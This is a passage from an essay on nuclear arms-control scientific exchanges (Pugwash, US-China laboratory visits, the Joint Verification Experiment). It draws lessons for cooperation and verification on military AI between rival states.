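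Critics of such exchanges could find support in Hecker's own account. He believes Chinese visitors cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer models. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, and he now considers China competitive in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without testing them. A rule against sharing classified information would not have stopped visitors from learning how a good laboratory works. But the exchange was small, and China could learn the same things from published research and from scientists who had studied in the West.

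### Meetings that survived the crises

The Pugwash conferences began in Canada in 1957, and the scientists attended as private individuals. They kept meeting even when relations between their governments were very bad, including in September 1968, weeks after Soviet tanks entered Prague. At their 1962 conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations on each other's territory to help monitor a nuclear test ban. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations, but he and Kennedy never agreed on inspections.

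Pugwash didn't always keep scientists in contact when relations broke down. Chinese scientists stopped attending around 1960 and returned only in the mid-1980s. By the time Hecker visited China in 1994, Du Xiangwan, a senior figure in its weapons programme, already knew several leading American arms control scientists through Pugwash.

The US National Academies' dialogue with Chinese scientists continued through the Cox affair. The academies advise the American government but are not part of it, and their Chinese partners were the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. Members of China's weapons academy could not meet staff from the American weapons laboratories after 1999, but they kept attending these talks. The two groups published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in 2008, long before the AI dialogues began comparing definitions.

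After moving to Stanford in 2005, Hecker could also resume contact with Hu's colleagues. They ran workshops on nuclear terrorism and tracing the origin of nuclear material, and compared technical assessments of North Korea's weapons. China restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013, so the workshops took place at Stanford's centre in Beijing until the pandemic interrupted them.

These talks show that an espionage scandal doesn't necessarily scare experts away from all contact. Many of the same people kept meeting when one of them worked for a university instead of a weapons laboratory. The historian Zuoyue Wang, who studies Chinese-American scientists, suggests that such exchanges may have depended on private relationships even when governments set the framework.

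The surviving talks achieved less than the Joint Verification Experiment. In a 2020 review of several US-China nuclear dialogues, Brad Roberts concluded that they had improved understanding but had not greatly reduced mistrust or produced lasting changes in policy. The talks may have survived partly because they required so little of either government.

### Approval, complexity and ownership

The cases differ in several ways that could explain why some went deeper than others.

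| Case | Official approval | Complexity | Civilian overlap | Who held the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early PALs, 1960s | US officials released the idea | Low | Little | Governments |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Mandate from the disarmament conference | High, but built up over 20 years | High, through earthquake research | Governments and research institutes |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Agreement between the two leaders | High, but only one quantity to measure | Little | Governments |
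| US-China laboratory exchange, 1994–1999 | Both governments, on a narrow list of subjects | Moderate | High, through nuclear power | Government laboratories |
| Pugwash and the National Academies | Governments allowed it but didn't run it | Usually low | Some | Individual scientists |

Official approval seems to matter most for practical work, because no scientist could set off a test explosion or open a weapons laboratory without it. But a government that approves an exchange can also end it, which makes this kind of cooperation fragile. The unofficial talks depended less on a particular president or official.

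In these cases, it helped that the science also had civilian uses, although this overlap often makes weapons harder to monitor. Seismologists could practise on earthquakes, which were a harmless subject, and the Americans and Chinese had a reason to keep working on nuclear security after 1999 because of nuclear power stations. Cooperation may depend on whether scientists can do the civilian work without showing each other the military work.

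The balance of knowledge also mattered. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so their scientists could meet roughly as equals. China had carried out about 45. Hecker acknowledged that China would have more to learn, and this imbalance probably made the exchange easier to attack in Washington. We can't tell which factor mattered most, because there are so few cases and all were chosen because some contact took place.

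### What would work for AI?

Sharing simple ideas should work for AI much as it did for PALs. An army could tell a rival that its drones fly home and hold their fire when they lose their radio link, and the rival's engineers could write their own version. Helping a rival teach its target-recognition software to detect when it is unsure would be much harder, because the engineers might have to compare training images and examples of failures. If Jeffrey Ding's explanation is right, they would also need to work together for some time, which is difficult without meeting.

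Engineers could prepare for an agreement that doesn't exist yet by following the example of the Group of Scientific Experts. They could practise monitoring ordinary commercial data centres, much as seismologists practised on earthquakes. Daley sees the group as a useful but imperfect model, because it took 20 years and worked within an existing arms control system. He wants short rounds of testing that engineers can revise as AI changes. A monitoring system designed 20 years ago would have been no use for large language models, which nobody was training then.

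The Joint Verification Experiment is harder to copy for military AI. A government can't change the size of a nuclear explosion after instruments have recorded it, but a drone's owner can rewrite its software after a joint test.

The biggest difference is who owns the technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. In 1994 the US government could approve an exchange and send scientists from its own laboratories. If it approved a joint test of a language model that advises commanders, the company that built the model might still refuse. The company might worry more about a competitor in California learning how the model works than about China learning it. Daley expects AI companies, cloud providers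 and chip makers to do much of the verification, and each would have different secrets to protect.

But private ownership could make simple sharing easier. The Pentagon had to decide to discuss PALs before the Soviets could hear about them. If export law allows it, an AI company can publish a safety method on its website, and engineers in China can read it the same day. The company probably can't publish an army's target pictures or records of failed tests, because those belong to the military. For that material, the US-China laboratory exchange is still a good guide, because governments would decide what their experts could share.

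Lasting contact may be harder to organise among AI experts than it was among nuclear scientists. Hu Side spent decades in China's weapons programme, so Americans could build a relationship with him over many visits. An AI engineer may change employers several times in ten years, and each employer can refuse permission to attend meetings. A national academy can easily invite university professors, but many of the people who know the newest models best work for companies, and the academy can't release them from their confidentiality agreements.
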